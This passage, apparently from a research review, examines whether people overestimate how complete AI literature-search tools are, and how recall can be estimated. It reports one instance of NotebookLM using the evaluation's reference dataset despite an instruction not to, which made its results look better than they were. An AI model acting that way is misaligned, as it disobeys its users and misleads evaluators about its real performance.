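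*Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025) compares two lists of what a piece of software should do, one by an AI and one by human experts, and includes people's ratings of completeness. Of the people who rated the AI's document "fully complete", 57% correctly identified it as the AI's. The study suggests that people may associate completeness with AI authorship, but guessing would have been right 50% of the time if they were choosing only between an AI and a human. Judging a software specification is also quite unlike judging a literature search.

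### Confidence that an answer is correct

The most careful measurements of misplaced confidence in AI are about correctness. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o had given to multiple-choice or trivia questions. Each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was correct. The researchers also measured the models' confidence from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, but did not show it to participants.

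One of their measures groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = weighted average of |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose someone gives 30 answers a 90% chance of being correct, and 18 (60%) are. They give another 10 answers a 50% chance, and five are correct. The error is 30 points for three-quarters of the answers and zero for the rest, which averages 22.5 points. The measure ignores the direction of each gap, so overconfidence in one group can't cancel underconfidence in another.

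By this measure, the models' confidence was much closer to the truth than people's. On the multiple-choice questions, people were mostly overconfident. They were also bad at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they were more confident in the correct one only about 60% of the time, compared with 75 to 78% for the models. In that respect, most people resembled Cleo, who always gave the same estimate.

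The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were unsure more often than usual and got only 50 to 63% right. Someone with a roughly accurate idea of how often a model is right in everyday use would have looked overconfident on this set. The choice of questions can't so easily explain why people had trouble telling which answers were wrong.

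In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were correct. Wording such as "I am not sure" also affected their confidence, and the gap between their confidence and the model's narrowed when the wording matched how confident the model was.

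Length could also affect users' beliefs about completeness, where it would be a more reasonable clue. A report that cites 60 papers usually covers more of the literature than one that cites 10, but a report's length doesn't show how much is missing.

Readers may also take a missing caveat as a sign of confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 25 people hard questions about capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI's answer. People chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time when it began by expressing certainty, and almost as often when it began with a plain statement such as "The answer is". When it expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

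If the same holds for research reports, readers will treat a report that doesn't mention its gaps much like one that claims to be thorough. But a result from trivia questions may not apply here, because an answer naming a capital city is either right or wrong, whereas most readers of a literature report presumably know that it can't include everything.

### Noticing that something is missing

The closest test of whether people notice omissions in AI output comes from *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025). Participants listed the steps they would take to plan events such as a staff retreat or a camping trip. Some also saw a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had secretly deleted an important step. GPT-4 then checked whether participants' own plans included that step.

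| | Plans with the deleted step, among people who saw the AI's plan | Among people who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people, who chose whether to see it) | 15% | 30% |
| Study 2 (300 people, assigned at random) | 18% | 25% |

People who declined the AI's plan in the first study may have known more about organising events, which would explain why the gap was smaller in the second. Even in the second study, people who saw the plan were 28% less likely to include the missing step. If the plan never prompted anyone to think of that step, then about seven in every 25 people who would have thought of it on their own didn't after seeing the plan.

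Participants had reasons to look for gaps. In the first study, they read in the instructions that AI systems can make mistakes, and the writer of the most complete plan for each event won $10. But more than half of the plans from people who took the advice were over 80% similar to the AI's text. Participants' confidence in themselves or in the AI didn't predict whether they would include the deleted step, though so few included it that a relationship would have been hard to detect.

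The advice still helped overall. In the first study, plans by people who took it covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for people who declined it. As with the mammography software, a tool can improve the overall result while making people less likely to notice what it missed.

Colombatto and colleagues did not ask participants how complete they thought the AI's plan was. Someone who left out the deleted step may have believed the plan was complete, or may have suspected a gap and not looked for it. Most people who worked without AI also missed the step. Still, nearly everyone knows something about dinner parties and camping, and can compare a plan with their own experience. People reading a report on an unfamiliar subject have much less to compare it with, so they probably find omissions harder to notice.

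Other experiments on AI summaries are related to this question but don't test it. *Traceable Text* (2024) examines whether links between phrases in a summary and passages in a medical note help readers notice hallucinations, or statements the model made up. Readers can use the links to check a false sentence, but an omitted finding has no sentence to check. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compares how summaries that stress benefits and summaries that stress harms affect people's opinions, which could change whether or not people notice that a side is missing.

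In *First Impressions* (2026), shoppers who had looked at a product could say whether they had all the information they needed to decide. They were less likely to want more information when an AI summary agreed with the customer reviews than when the two conflicted. If the summary was based on similar reviews, this agreement was little evidence of what was missing. One participant saw positive reviews and a positive summary but still felt underinformed because they didn't know much about cameras. Apparently, people can sometimes recognize that they need more information because they know little about the subject.

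Users notice some omissions. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) describes complaints about one-sided answers from tools such as Perplexity; one participant wanted "the flip side of the argument". This may be the easiest kind of gap to spot, since anyone who knows that a question is controversial knows there should be another side. Readers have no similar reason to suspect that a paper is missing when they have never heard of its subject.

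### What researchers check

Researchers who use AI tools often say they distrust them, but the checks they describe are mostly on the papers the tools found. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight researchers from fields including biology, English and computer science. One who used the tools daily said, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." The researchers complained of invented papers and misattributed findings. To catch these, they compared the AI's statements with the original PDFs or searched for titles in Google Scholar to see whether the papers existed.

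In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 15 researchers thought aloud while they worked with Elicit and with Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citations and similarity. Eight repeatedly verified details such as names, years and citations. All 15 relied on clues to a paper's credibility, such as whether they knew the author's work.

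The researchers mostly used familiar author names to decide whether to trust the papers they were shown, but knowing the authors could also help them find omissions. For example, a specialist who can name five central papers and sees only three of them in a report knows that its search was weak.

Nine of the 15 worried about where the tools got their information or how they chose it. One didn't know how many databases a tool could search, and considered this a limitation for studies that have to report their sources. Another couldn't work out why a tool added some papers and not others. In *HiPaper* (2026), a participant worried that AI "may have certain preferences and overlook some important information". CoSLR's users asked for it to cover more databases.

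Some researchers suspect that AI tools miss things, just as the biologists in Mansourian and Ford's interviews worried that their own searches did. We don't know how much these researchers think the tools miss. A researcher who suspects that a report lacks a few papers would still be badly overconfident if the tool had found only 15 of 102, as Claude Code did in the Spanish plume test without a library login.

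The way a tool asks for feedback may also direct people's attention to what the tool found. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), an agent drafted a list of findings about the impact of research, and reviewers could accept, edit or reject each one. They added none of their own. There may have been little to add, because the designers had made the agent err on the side of including too much. But the reviewers' task was to prune the list, and they had no independent list to compare it with, so the lack of additions is weak evidence that the list was complete.

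### Overestimating one's own knowledge

Some people stop searching because they already feel well informed. A participant in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025) sent Perplexity a single query about AI in education and decided the answer was enough, partly because they felt they already had "a good understanding of the topic at hand". Psychologists have found that searching online can itself make people feel well informed.

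Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, concluded from nine experiments that people who search the internet for explanations overrate their own understanding as a result. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for how long people spent and what they read. According to Pacific Standard's *Searching the Internet Creates an Illusion of Knowledge*, it extended to topics unrelated to people's searches.

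In experiments summarised by the British Psychological Society, Adrian Ward similarly found that people who used Google during a test became more confident in their own memory. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on a second test without Google than other participants did, but they scored no higher.

In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the finding that people who search for explanations rate their ability to explain things more highly than people who only read the same explanations. They also looked for the cause. In the last of four experiments, some participants did no searching but saw a list of results with short previews before reading. They were as confident as the people who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh think the previews make the text feel familiar when people read it.

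The effect also seems to depend on the person. In *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem* (2025), access to a search engine raised self-ratings among people who started with a low opinion of their abilities, but changed them little among people who started with a high one.

Overrating one's understanding is a different error from overestimating recall. Eliseev and Marsh's readers and searchers had the same explanations, and so the same share of the available information, but they differed in how well they thought they could explain it. Someone who reads an AI report based on 20 of the 100 papers on a subject could know that it leaves out 80 and still overrate their grasp of the 20 it covers. They could also believe that the report covers 80 papers and admit to understanding none of them.

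Feeling knowledgeable could still lead someone to overestimate how complete a report is. They may see no need for another search, or assume that they would have heard of any important paper the report left out. But real knowledge of a subject also makes gaps easier to spot, and none of these experiments measured beliefs about missing documents.

AI advice may have a similar effect on self-confidence. In Colombatto and colleagues' second study, seeing the AI's plan made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. The comparison group planned without advice, so the study can't show whether an AI answer inflates self-confidence more than a web search would.

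### AI answers compared with web search

Recent experiments comparing AI with web search have measured what people learn, decide or feel. None of the three described here compares users' estimates of completeness with a reference set. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), Mittal, Blodgett and Liao randomly assigned people to use either ChatGPT or Google for eight days to learn about nutrition and meal planning. The Google group added "-ai" to their queries to remove Google's AI summaries. Everyone took a test before and after.

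The ChatGPT group learned less on average, especially where the test called for critical judgement. Mittal and colleagues also conclude from people's daily diaries that chatting may narrow what users ask and lead them to explore less of a subject. This might leave users unaware of what they haven't seen. But the ChatGPT group also felt less in control of their search, and people who feel that way may well suspect that something is missing.

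In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answered health questions using a page of ordinary links, an AI overview or an AI assistant. They answered correctly less often when the overview was wrong. They also opened few web pages, but this may be because the questions needed only a yes or no, which people could often get from the snippets on the results page. Accepting a wrong answer is a form of overreliance, but it doesn't show whether people thought the overview was based on all the evidence.

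In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Frommholz (2026) tested a social science search engine with and without AI summaries of its results. The 30 participants were slightly more confident in their decisions with the summaries, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study this small could easily miss a modest effect. Even a clear increase in confidence would count as overconfidence only if people's decisions had not improved to match.

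### Are AI tools likely to make overconfidence worse?

An AI report looks more finished than a list of search results. Its introduction, connected argument and perhaps sixty citations could each make the search behind it seem thorough. Lahlou and colleagues observe that AI-written reviews look well informed at first but show gaps and a lack of depth on closer reading. They think better prompts can fix most of the problems they found, but not the problem that "you don't know what you don't get". Spotting what is missing takes knowledge that comes from reading the literature, which people hope AI will save them from doing.

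A report also doesn't show what else the search found, whereas someone who stops on the second page of Google's results can see that there is a third. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the unread results are still documents that the search found. Seeing them doesn't directly show a user what the search missed, and a third page full of irrelevant results might even convince the user that there is nothing good left to find.

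Researchers have tested only parts of this argument, and they measured outcomes other than people's estimates of recall. Longer explanations made people surer that an answer was correct, and an incomplete AI plan made them less likely to supply the missing step. No one seems to have tested whether a polished report or the absence of leftovers raises people's estimates of recall.

The main counterargument is that people know AI is unreliable. If a researcher today expects an AI tool to find 60% of the relevant papers and it finds 40%, they are off by 20 points, much less than Blair and Maron's lawyers apparently were. A user who is suspicious enough could even underestimate how much the tool found.

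The interviews support the premise that researchers distrust AI, but their distrust is mainly about invented or misdescribed papers. Users can check each citation for these errors, and may trust the report more if they find none. In the Spanish plume test, such checks would have found nothing wrong, although every tool missed most of the articles without a library login. If invented citations keep getting rarer, researchers will lose their best-known reason for doubting AI reports, whether or not recall improves.

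Distrust may not change what people do, either. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that an interface linking an AI's claims to evidence made people trust the model less, without significantly changing how much they relied on it. The experiment did not cover missing papers, so it does not show whether people who distrust a tool also give lower estimates of its recall.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take the papers found by one search and show them to one group as a list of results and to another as an AI-written report citing the same papers. Both groups would then estimate what share of the relevant literature they had seen. Since recall would be identical, any difference between their estimates would come from the format. Researchers could then use a reference set of relevant papers to calculate the actual share and see which group was closer.

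## Does hiding the search process make users' judgments worse?

People who read an AI tool's report may not know which databases it searched or what it searched for, as they would if they had typed the queries themselves. Opacity is the degree to which users cannot see where a tool searched, what queries it ran, what it discarded and why it stopped. Opacity could easily make omissions harder for users to suspect, but people also overestimated how much their searches had found when they used older systems that hid much less.

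### Five things a tool can hide

A tool can hide the collection it searched, its queries, its rule for ranking or selecting documents, the documents it discarded, and why it stopped searching. Each would give a user different information about what is missing.

The collection a tool searches is the simplest part of the search process to interpret. Someone who knows that Elicit searches only Semantic Scholar can expect it to miss any studies that Semantic Scholar doesn't list, and can look for them elsewhere. But such gaps accounted for only about an eighth of the publications that Elicit missed in Lau and Golder's test.

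A user who knows the subject and can see a tool's queries may notice which words it didn't try. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of deep-research agents, uses a measure that could help. It traces each word in an agent's query to the first of three sources that contains it: the user's question, the agent's earlier queries, or the documents it has retrieved. If none of them contains the word, that suggests it came from the model's memory. If nearly every word comes from the question, the agent probably hasn't picked up the other terms that authors use.

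People can overlook a problem with search queries even when they can see them. *Query Reformulation* (Hearst, 2009) reproduces eight queries that one person typed into Google to find out how many people had bought the new Harry Potter book. All eight contained the book's full title and the word "sales". The person tried "quantity sales", then "actual quantity sales", then the same words in a different order.

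Users who knew the ranking or selection rule could work out what kind of document is likely to be missing. A rule that favours often-cited papers, for example, will tend to push new ones down the list. But users mostly have to guess the rule. One researcher told Nogueira and colleagues that Google Scholar sometimes seems to suggest a paper because of who wrote it or how many citations it has. The medical search engine PubMed links each article to related ones, and Hearst calls these links a "black box" because users can't see why one article counts as related and another doesn't. Even so, in a week of logs from 2007, users clicked on a related article in 18.5% of the sessions in which they ran a query and opened an abstract.

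A list of discarded documents lets users check a tool's rejections for mistakes. If Gemini had listed the 242 records it reported rejecting in the Spanish plume test, a user could have checked whether any were relevant, but the list would not have included records that its searches missed.

If users can see why a search stopped, they can tell whether it ran out of new material or ran out of time or money. *DeepStress* (2026), which tests search agents on increasingly poor documents, found large differences in how many searches the agents ran. Agents based on GPT models often searched little at a low effort setting and much more at a high one. A user who doesn't know the setting may get a short search without realising it.

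*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* also measures the share of documents at each step that the agent had not already retrieved. If 60% were new when the agent stopped, and many of them were relevant, it almost certainly stopped too soon. If only 2% were new, it may have found nearly everything, or it may have kept sending the same query in different words. Another of the study's measures, query drift, gives some idea of which is more likely:

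drift = 1 − cos(first query, last query)

Here, each query is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Drift is zero if the lists for the first and last queries point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. Finding few new documents after a large drift is better evidence of high recall than finding few after no drift. But the formula ignores the queries in between, so an agent that tried very different terms and then returned to its original wording would have a drift of zero.

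Even someone who could see all of this would not know how many relevant documents exist, but they would have a better idea of where to look for more.

### Why opacity might make people overconfident

A user who sees that a tool sent three similar queries to one database has good reason to expect omissions. A user who sees only the finished report has to judge it by other things, such as its length or how useful it seems, which can be poor guides to recall. Hiding the process might therefore raise users' estimates of recall and make them respond less to how well a particular search went. Ana, the imaginary searcher whose estimates were thirty points too high but rose and fell with recall, could become more like Cleo, who guessed 70% every time.

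This argument assumes that people would look at the process if they could, understand it and draw the right conclusion. It also assumes that a hidden process reassures them, but some might distrust it and think the tool missed more than it did.

STAIRS hid very little of the search from its users, who chose the documents, wrote the queries and decided when to stop. Recall still averaged 20%, so searches can miss most of the relevant documents even when the tool isn't opaque. If Blair and Maron were right about what the lawyers believed, users can also be overconfident without an opaque tool. But the lawyers who approved the results usually hadn't written the queries, so they saw less of the search than the paralegals did.

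The STAIRS study also can't show that hiding the search process is harmless, because Blair and Maron had no comparison group that used the same system with the process hidden. Lawyers in such a group might have been even more confident. To find out whether hiding the process makes users' judgments worse, researchers have to vary what people can see while keeping the search system the same.

### Hidden, visible and editable queries

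Jürgen Koenemann and Nicholas Belkin published an experiment of this kind in 1996. It used relevance feedback, in which a person marks some results as relevant and the program adds words from them to the query. Sixty-four people with no background in information retrieval each did two 20-minute tasks, searching 75,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles with the same search engine. Different groups saw different amounts of what the program did to their queries (Koenemann, 1996, *Supporting Interactive Information Retrieval Through Relevance Feedback*). *Modern Information Retrieval* (Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, 1999) reports how many rounds of searching each group needed.

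| Group | What the program did with the query | Average rounds of searching |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Added no words | 8.2 |
| Hidden | Added words without showing them | 7.7 |
| Visible | Added words and showed them | 8.8 |
| Editable | Showed the words and let people edit the list | 5.8 |

People who could edit the list got significantly better results than the control group, and in fewer rounds. The hidden and visible groups' results fell in between. Seeing the added words without being able to edit them had no clear benefit, and the visible group needed about one more round on average than the hidden group. The difference seems to have come from control over the query, and visibility seems to have mattered mainly because people can't edit words they can't see.

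Koenemann and Belkin measured precision among the top 5, 10, 30 and 100 results. This gives some information about recall too, because for any one topic:

recall in the top 100 = (precision in the top 100 × 100) / number of relevant documents

If a topic has 200 relevant articles and only the top 100 results count, raising precision from 40% to 50% raises recall from 20% to 25%.

All the participants preferred relevance feedback to the basic system, and several liked the "lazy" approach of picking from suggested words instead of thinking up their own. Koenemann concluded that control improved satisfaction as well as performance. Neither account of the experiment mentions asking participants how much they thought they had found.

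Giving users control doesn't always increase recall. In an experiment with 61 people, Kelly and Fu (2006) found in *Elicitation of Term Relevance Feedback* that words people chose themselves improved precision, but automatic expansion did better on measures of recall. This kind of expansion assumes that the top results are relevant and adds words from them to the query, so it can run, and go wrong, without the user seeing anything. Hearst notes that it is unreliable when the top results aren't relevant.

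### Boolean and semantic searching

Professional searchers face a similar choice between queries they can inspect and automatic methods that may find more. A Boolean query uses AND, OR and NOT to specify exactly which words a document must contain. The Noisy Channel's *transparency in information retrieval* (2008) describes the appeal of such queries as "what you ask is what you get", but adds that most people find them extremely difficult to write. Ranked searching lets people type a few words, then orders the results by a formula they can't easily follow. Semantic searching, which looks for documents with a similar meaning, is usually even harder to follow, because a relevant paper can rank low even if it contains every word of the query.

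Inspecting a query is most useful to someone who knows what should be in it. A medical librarian who sees "heart attack" in a Boolean query without "myocardial infarction" can predict which papers the search will miss and add the term in a minute. The librarian can also publish the query so that others can criticise it or run it again later. With a semantic search, there may be no missing word to find, and the same question may return different papers after the provider changes the model.

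These are good reasons for professionals to prefer Boolean queries, but they don't show that the preference makes anyone better at judging recall. In *Exploring search behaviour across expertise levels*, Russell-Rose and Svarre (2026) compared how search professionals and master's students revised their queries and how well they searched, using controlled tasks in digital health. Participants built queries either in a graphical interface or by filling in a form. Both interfaces keep the query in view, so comparing them can't show what a professional would gain or lose by switching to a search that hides it.

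Preferring visible queries may also lower recall somewhat. Koenemann cites earlier experiments in which ranked searching generally had better recall and precision than exact matching. However, the human searches in Lau and Golder's comparison had far higher recall than Elicit's, though the two kinds of search differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to visible queries.

The evidence that hiding the search process lowers recall is weak. Koenemann and Belkin found little benefit from letting people see what the program was doing, and automatic methods sometimes find more than people do. But people do seem to do worse when they can't change a query, at least if they know enough to improve it.

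### Misunderstanding a hidden process

Finding fewer documents is different from holding mistaken beliefs about the missing ones. A 2001 study by Muramatsu and Pratt, summarised in Hearst's *The Design of Search User Interfaces* (2009), shows how hidden processing can mislead people. Fourteen participants compared search engines that treated the same query differently. Some returned only pages containing all the words, while others returned pages containing any of them.

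Some participants mistakenly thought the stricter engine returned fewer documents because it covered a smaller collection, and most had no explanation. Suppose a four-word query returns 30 pages from the strict engine and 3,000 from the other. Someone who thinks the strict engine has a smaller collection will probably give up on it, even though removing one word from the query might bring up hundreds more pages.

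The participants also searched for "to be or not to be" and got no results, because the engine ignored very common words. Two-thirds couldn't explain why, even roughly. Anyone who didn't know the rule might reasonably conclude that the engine had no pages containing the line. Two-thirds also didn't expect "boat fire" and "fire boat" to return different results, so they probably wouldn't have tried reordering the words to find more.

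Hearst also describes a 1997 study by Pollock and Hockley, in which some novice searchers concluded after a failed first attempt that either they were bad at searching or the system had nothing relevant. They weren't familiar with the idea of trying again with different words.

Muramatsu and Pratt showed people how a search engine had changed their queries and studied whether they understood the changes. But someone can understand that an engine requires every word and still not know whether it missed ten relevant pages or ten thousand. The study therefore supports the claim that hidden processing gives people wrong ideas about why a search failed. It doesn't show that participants overestimated recall, and any who wrongly thought that an engine had a small collection may even have underestimated what it had found.

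Showing people more of the search process might not help if they can't interpret it. In *Investigating searchers' mental models to inform search explanations*, Thomas, von Billerbeck and colleagues surveyed more than 400 people and interviewed 11 about how web search engines choose and rank results, and found that their understanding was relatively unsophisticated. Beaulieu (1997), in *Experiments on interfaces to support query expansion*, treats the mental effort an interface demands as a separate design problem, alongside how much the interface shows and who controls it. A full record of an agent's work could include hundreds of queries and pages, and many users would probably not read it.

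### Visible effort

Showing the search process could also make people overconfident. In one experiment in *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011), 266 people looked for flights on a simulated travel site. Some waited with only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares coming in. Everyone got the same flights. Those who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

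In another experiment, 118 people tried two travel sites and chose between them. One gave instant results, and the other took 30 or 60 seconds to return the same flights. When the slower site showed its work, more than 60% of people preferred it. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 23% after a 60-second one.

These experiments measured how people valued a service, but in a third experiment, 143 people also estimated how many websites the service had searched. Before getting their results, some of them saw a message that the service was about to search 100 sites, and a list of about that many. Participants also rated the service's effort on a scale that combined effort, expertise and thoroughness.

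| What people saw | Wait | Average estimate of sites searched | Average effort rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | None | 18.8 | 5.07 |
| List of about 100 sites, then results | None | 25.1 | 5.13 |
| Progress bar | 30 seconds | 21.3 | 4.59 |
| List of about 100 sites, then progress bar | 30 seconds | 53.3 | 4.75 |
| Changing display of sites and fares | 30 seconds | 28.1 | 5.50 |

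People's estimates of how many sites the service had searched rose most when they saw a static list and then waited, while the changing display most increased how much effort they thought it had made. Someone could therefore think a search was very thorough without thinking it covered more sites. The static list was much more persuasive when a 30-second wait followed it than when results appeared instantly. AI research tools often take several minutes, which may also make their claims about how much they searched more convincing.

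A fourth experiment comes closer to measuring calibration, because the site told all 116 people whether it was searching 3 sites or 36. Those told 3 later estimated 7.2 on average, and those told 36 estimated 13.0, a difference of only about 6 when the real difference was 33. People who saw the changing display gave higher estimates than those who didn't (11.9 against 8.7), by about the same amount whether the site had searched 3 or 36. The display therefore made people more accurate about the larger search and less accurate about the smaller one.

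The number of sites searched doesn't measure recall, since one site could list nearly every flight and 36 could all miss the same airline. A display that makes a search seem wider regardless of how wide it was would still be a poor guide to completeness.

Visible effort doesn't impress people when they can see that the outcome is bad. In Buell and Norton's last experiment, 280 people used a fake dating site that returned one "perfect match" with an attractive, average or unattractive photo. After a 15-second wait, showing the site's work raised its rating from 3.05 to 4.06 when the photo was attractive, but lowered it from 3.23 to 2.47 when the photo was unattractive. Ratings may not fall in the same way when a search misses relevant results. A search with 7% recall and 100% precision looks like a good outcome, so users have no reason to rate it lower for showing its work.

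### Sources and search traces in AI tools

References show some of what a tool found, so they are a limited kind of search trace. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 people in the United States. People trusted the answers more when they came with reference links, and broken links raised trust as much as valid ones. The trust score combined five ratings, including one for how complete the answer was. The ratings tended to move together, so people probably also thought answers with references were more complete, but this is an inference from the combined score.

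Li and Aral also found that people trusted the same information less when they thought AI had produced it. A reference list may therefore partly correct some people's underestimates and add to other people's overestimates. But if invalid links raise trust as much as valid ones, the list can't help people tell a good search from a bad one.

AI research tools often show what they are searching for and reading, as well as their references. According to *InterDeepResearch* (2026), these displays are usually simplified and incomplete. One user of OpenAI Deep Research could see when it was searching and when it was reading a page, but found the information "very limited". Participants wanted to pause the research or change its direction. One sometimes wanted to tell an agent to explore more widely when it got stuck on details. Koenemann and Belkin's results with 1990s search engines suggest that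 this kind of control would help more than a better view of the agent's progress, if those results carry over to AI research tools.

An accurate count of searches can still mislead users. In *DeepStress*, GPT-based agents generally searched more when the documents they retrieved were worse. Sixty searches could mean that an agent was thorough, or that the first fifty found nothing useful. Users who treat a higher count as a sign of a better search would therefore sometimes rate the worse search higher.

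Records of what went wrong are more useful for judging omissions. In the Spanish plume test, a user who learned from the search record that the American Meteorological Society's website had blocked Claude Code could have looked there for the missing articles.

Some gaps would have been visible even without a record of the search. Before the library login, Claude Code found nothing from five of the seven publisher groups, so a meteorologist might have noticed the missing journals by reading the results. Al Kalbani and colleagues recommend checking for missing publishers and older articles. But readers can only do this if they know what to expect, and a blocked website in a record is easier to recognise than a journal missing from the results.

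How a tool searched can also change what a good result means. NotebookLM searched for the Spanish plume articles itself, but it used the public dataset from the review that the researchers were using as their reference set, despite an instruction not to. Al Kalbani and colleagues didn't score the search. Someone who saw only a list of articles copied from that dataset could have taken it as proof that the tool searches very well, but on a topic that nobody had reviewed, the tool would have to find the articles itself.

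Al Kalbani and colleagues were experts deliberately looking for failures, and they did not test whether ordinary users would read the same records or lower their estimates of recall after doing so. None of the experiments described here compared people's estimates of recall when the process was hidden with their estimates when it was visible, so the evidence on what users believe is less direct than the evidence on recall. It is also mixed. Hidden processing led some people to explain missing results incorrectly, while displays of work led others to think that a service had searched more widely, whether or not it had. A progress display that lists the pages an agent has read but omits the ones it couldn't open may well make users more confident than no display at all.

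## How can the amount of missed material be estimated?

Even someone who knew every query a tool ran and every page it read would have to estimate how many relevant documents it missed. They could check whether it found papers they already knew about, read a sample of the documents it rejected, compare its results with another search's, or project how many more it would have found if it had kept searching. All four methods rest on assumptions about documents nobody has looked at, so they can produce precise figures that are badly wrong.

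### Checking for known papers

Searchers can test a query by listing some relevant papers beforehand and counting how many of them it finds. Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, call the result relative recall:

relative recall = known papers the query finds / known papers in the database

They recommend gathering the list from varied sources, such as earlier reviews and experts' suggestions, but not from the databases that the query will search. In a database that accepts long queries, the searcher can join the papers' identification numbers with OR and combine them with the query using AND, which returns only the known papers that the query finds. Searching for the same numbers followed by NOT and the query returns the known papers it misses, and their abstracts may contain a term that the query lacks.

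Suppose a searcher knows of 25 relevant papers, the database lists 20 of them, and the query finds 16. Relative recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%, because it excludes the five papers that no query could find in that database. As an estimate of how much of the literature the search covered, the figure is 16 out of 25, or 64%. Estimates from a list this short are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 56% to 94%.

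The method assumes that the known papers are as hard to find as the unknown ones. The known papers are probably easier to find, since people tend to know papers that are widely cited and use a field's usual terms. Lagisz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective way to judge whether a list is representative. They also suggest revising the query after looking at the papers it missed. This can increase the share of listed papers it finds by more than it increases overall recall. Setting aside part of the list for a final test would avoid this problem.

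With an AI research tool, the user can look for the known papers in its report. But if the list of known papers comes from a published review, the tool may look better than it is, because that review may have been in the model's training data. Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues (2026), in *GUEST*, cite an analysis of 29 papers that tested language models on selecting studies. Among the papers that used published reviews as the standard, only one reported choosing reviews that could not have been in the training data. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend testing tools during new reviews instead.

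Reviewers rarely report checks of this kind. Lagisz and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews from various fields and 100 protocols (advance plans) for Cochrane reviews, all published in 2022. One review and one protocol mentioned a known-item check. Other teams may have done one without reporting it, especially since 78 of the protocols mentioned involving an information specialist.

### Sampling rejected documents

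Suppose reviewers have found 100 relevant documents and discarded another 10,000 without reading them. They then read 500 of the discarded documents, chosen at random, and 5 turn out to be relevant.

estimated number missed = 10,000 × 5/500 = 100

estimated recall = 100 / (100 + 100) = 50%

Five is a small number, so chance could easily have made it higher or lower. The table shows the 95% confidence interval.

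| | Share of discarded documents that are relevant | Documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.33% | 33 | 75% |
| Best estimate | 1% | 100 | 50% |
| Upper limit | 2.3% | 230 | 30% |

After reading 500 documents, the reviewers know only that recall is probably between 30% and 75%. If they read 2,000 and found 20 relevant ones, the range would narrow to between 39% and 62%.

The estimate is also sensitive to mistakes in judging relevance. A reader who wrongly accepts one irrelevant document in a hundred would count about five extra documents as relevant in the sample of 500. This would double the estimated number missed and lower estimated recall from 50% to 33%.

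Lawyers call the share of discarded documents that are relevant "elusion". Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, point out that low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall, because recall also depends on how many documents the reviewers discarded. Suppose reviewers find 100 relevant documents and discard 10,000 others. Elusion of 1% would mean that they missed 100 relevant documents, half of the total. If they had discarded only 1,000, the same elusion would mean ten missed documents and a recall of 91%.

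Some legal teams accept a review if a sample of the discarded documents contains nothing relevant. But even if a sample of 500 contained none, about 60 relevant documents could remain among the 10,000, which would put recall at 63%. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, describe a further problem with this test. Teams that fail it often review more documents and then draw another sample. If they repeat this until they pass, they are more likely to stop on a sample that missed the remaining relevant documents by chance.

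### Deciding when to stop reading

Many reviewers use a screening program that learns from each document they judge and shows them the most promising ones next. This saves time only if they stop before judging every document, but then they can't know how many relevant ones remain.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule tells them when they can be fairly confident of having reached a chosen level of recall. At some point, the reviewers stop following the program's ranking and read unread documents at random. Suppose they have found 100 relevant documents, have 10,000 left and want 95% recall. They have fallen short if at least six relevant documents remain, because 100 out of 106 is 94.3%. If exactly six remain, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains none of them is approximately:

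(1 − *n* / 10,000)^6

The reviewers can stop when this chance falls below 5%, which requires sampling about 3,900 documents. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items without putting them back. If the sample contains relevant documents, the reviewers add them to the total found and recalculate.

Confirming that a search has reached its recall target takes a lot of reading because even a few missed documents would put recall below the target. In one collection that Callaghan and Müller-Hansen used, 47 of 5,999 documents were relevant. The simulated reviewers reached 95% recall when they had found 45, but they then had to rule out the possibility that three or more of the remaining 5,029 documents were relevant.

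The researchers tested several rules on 21 collections from completed reviews, where they already knew which documents were relevant. They ran each rule 100 times per collection with a target of 95% recall.

| Stopping rule | Runs that missed the target | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Test a random sample of unread documents | 3.29% | 15% on average |
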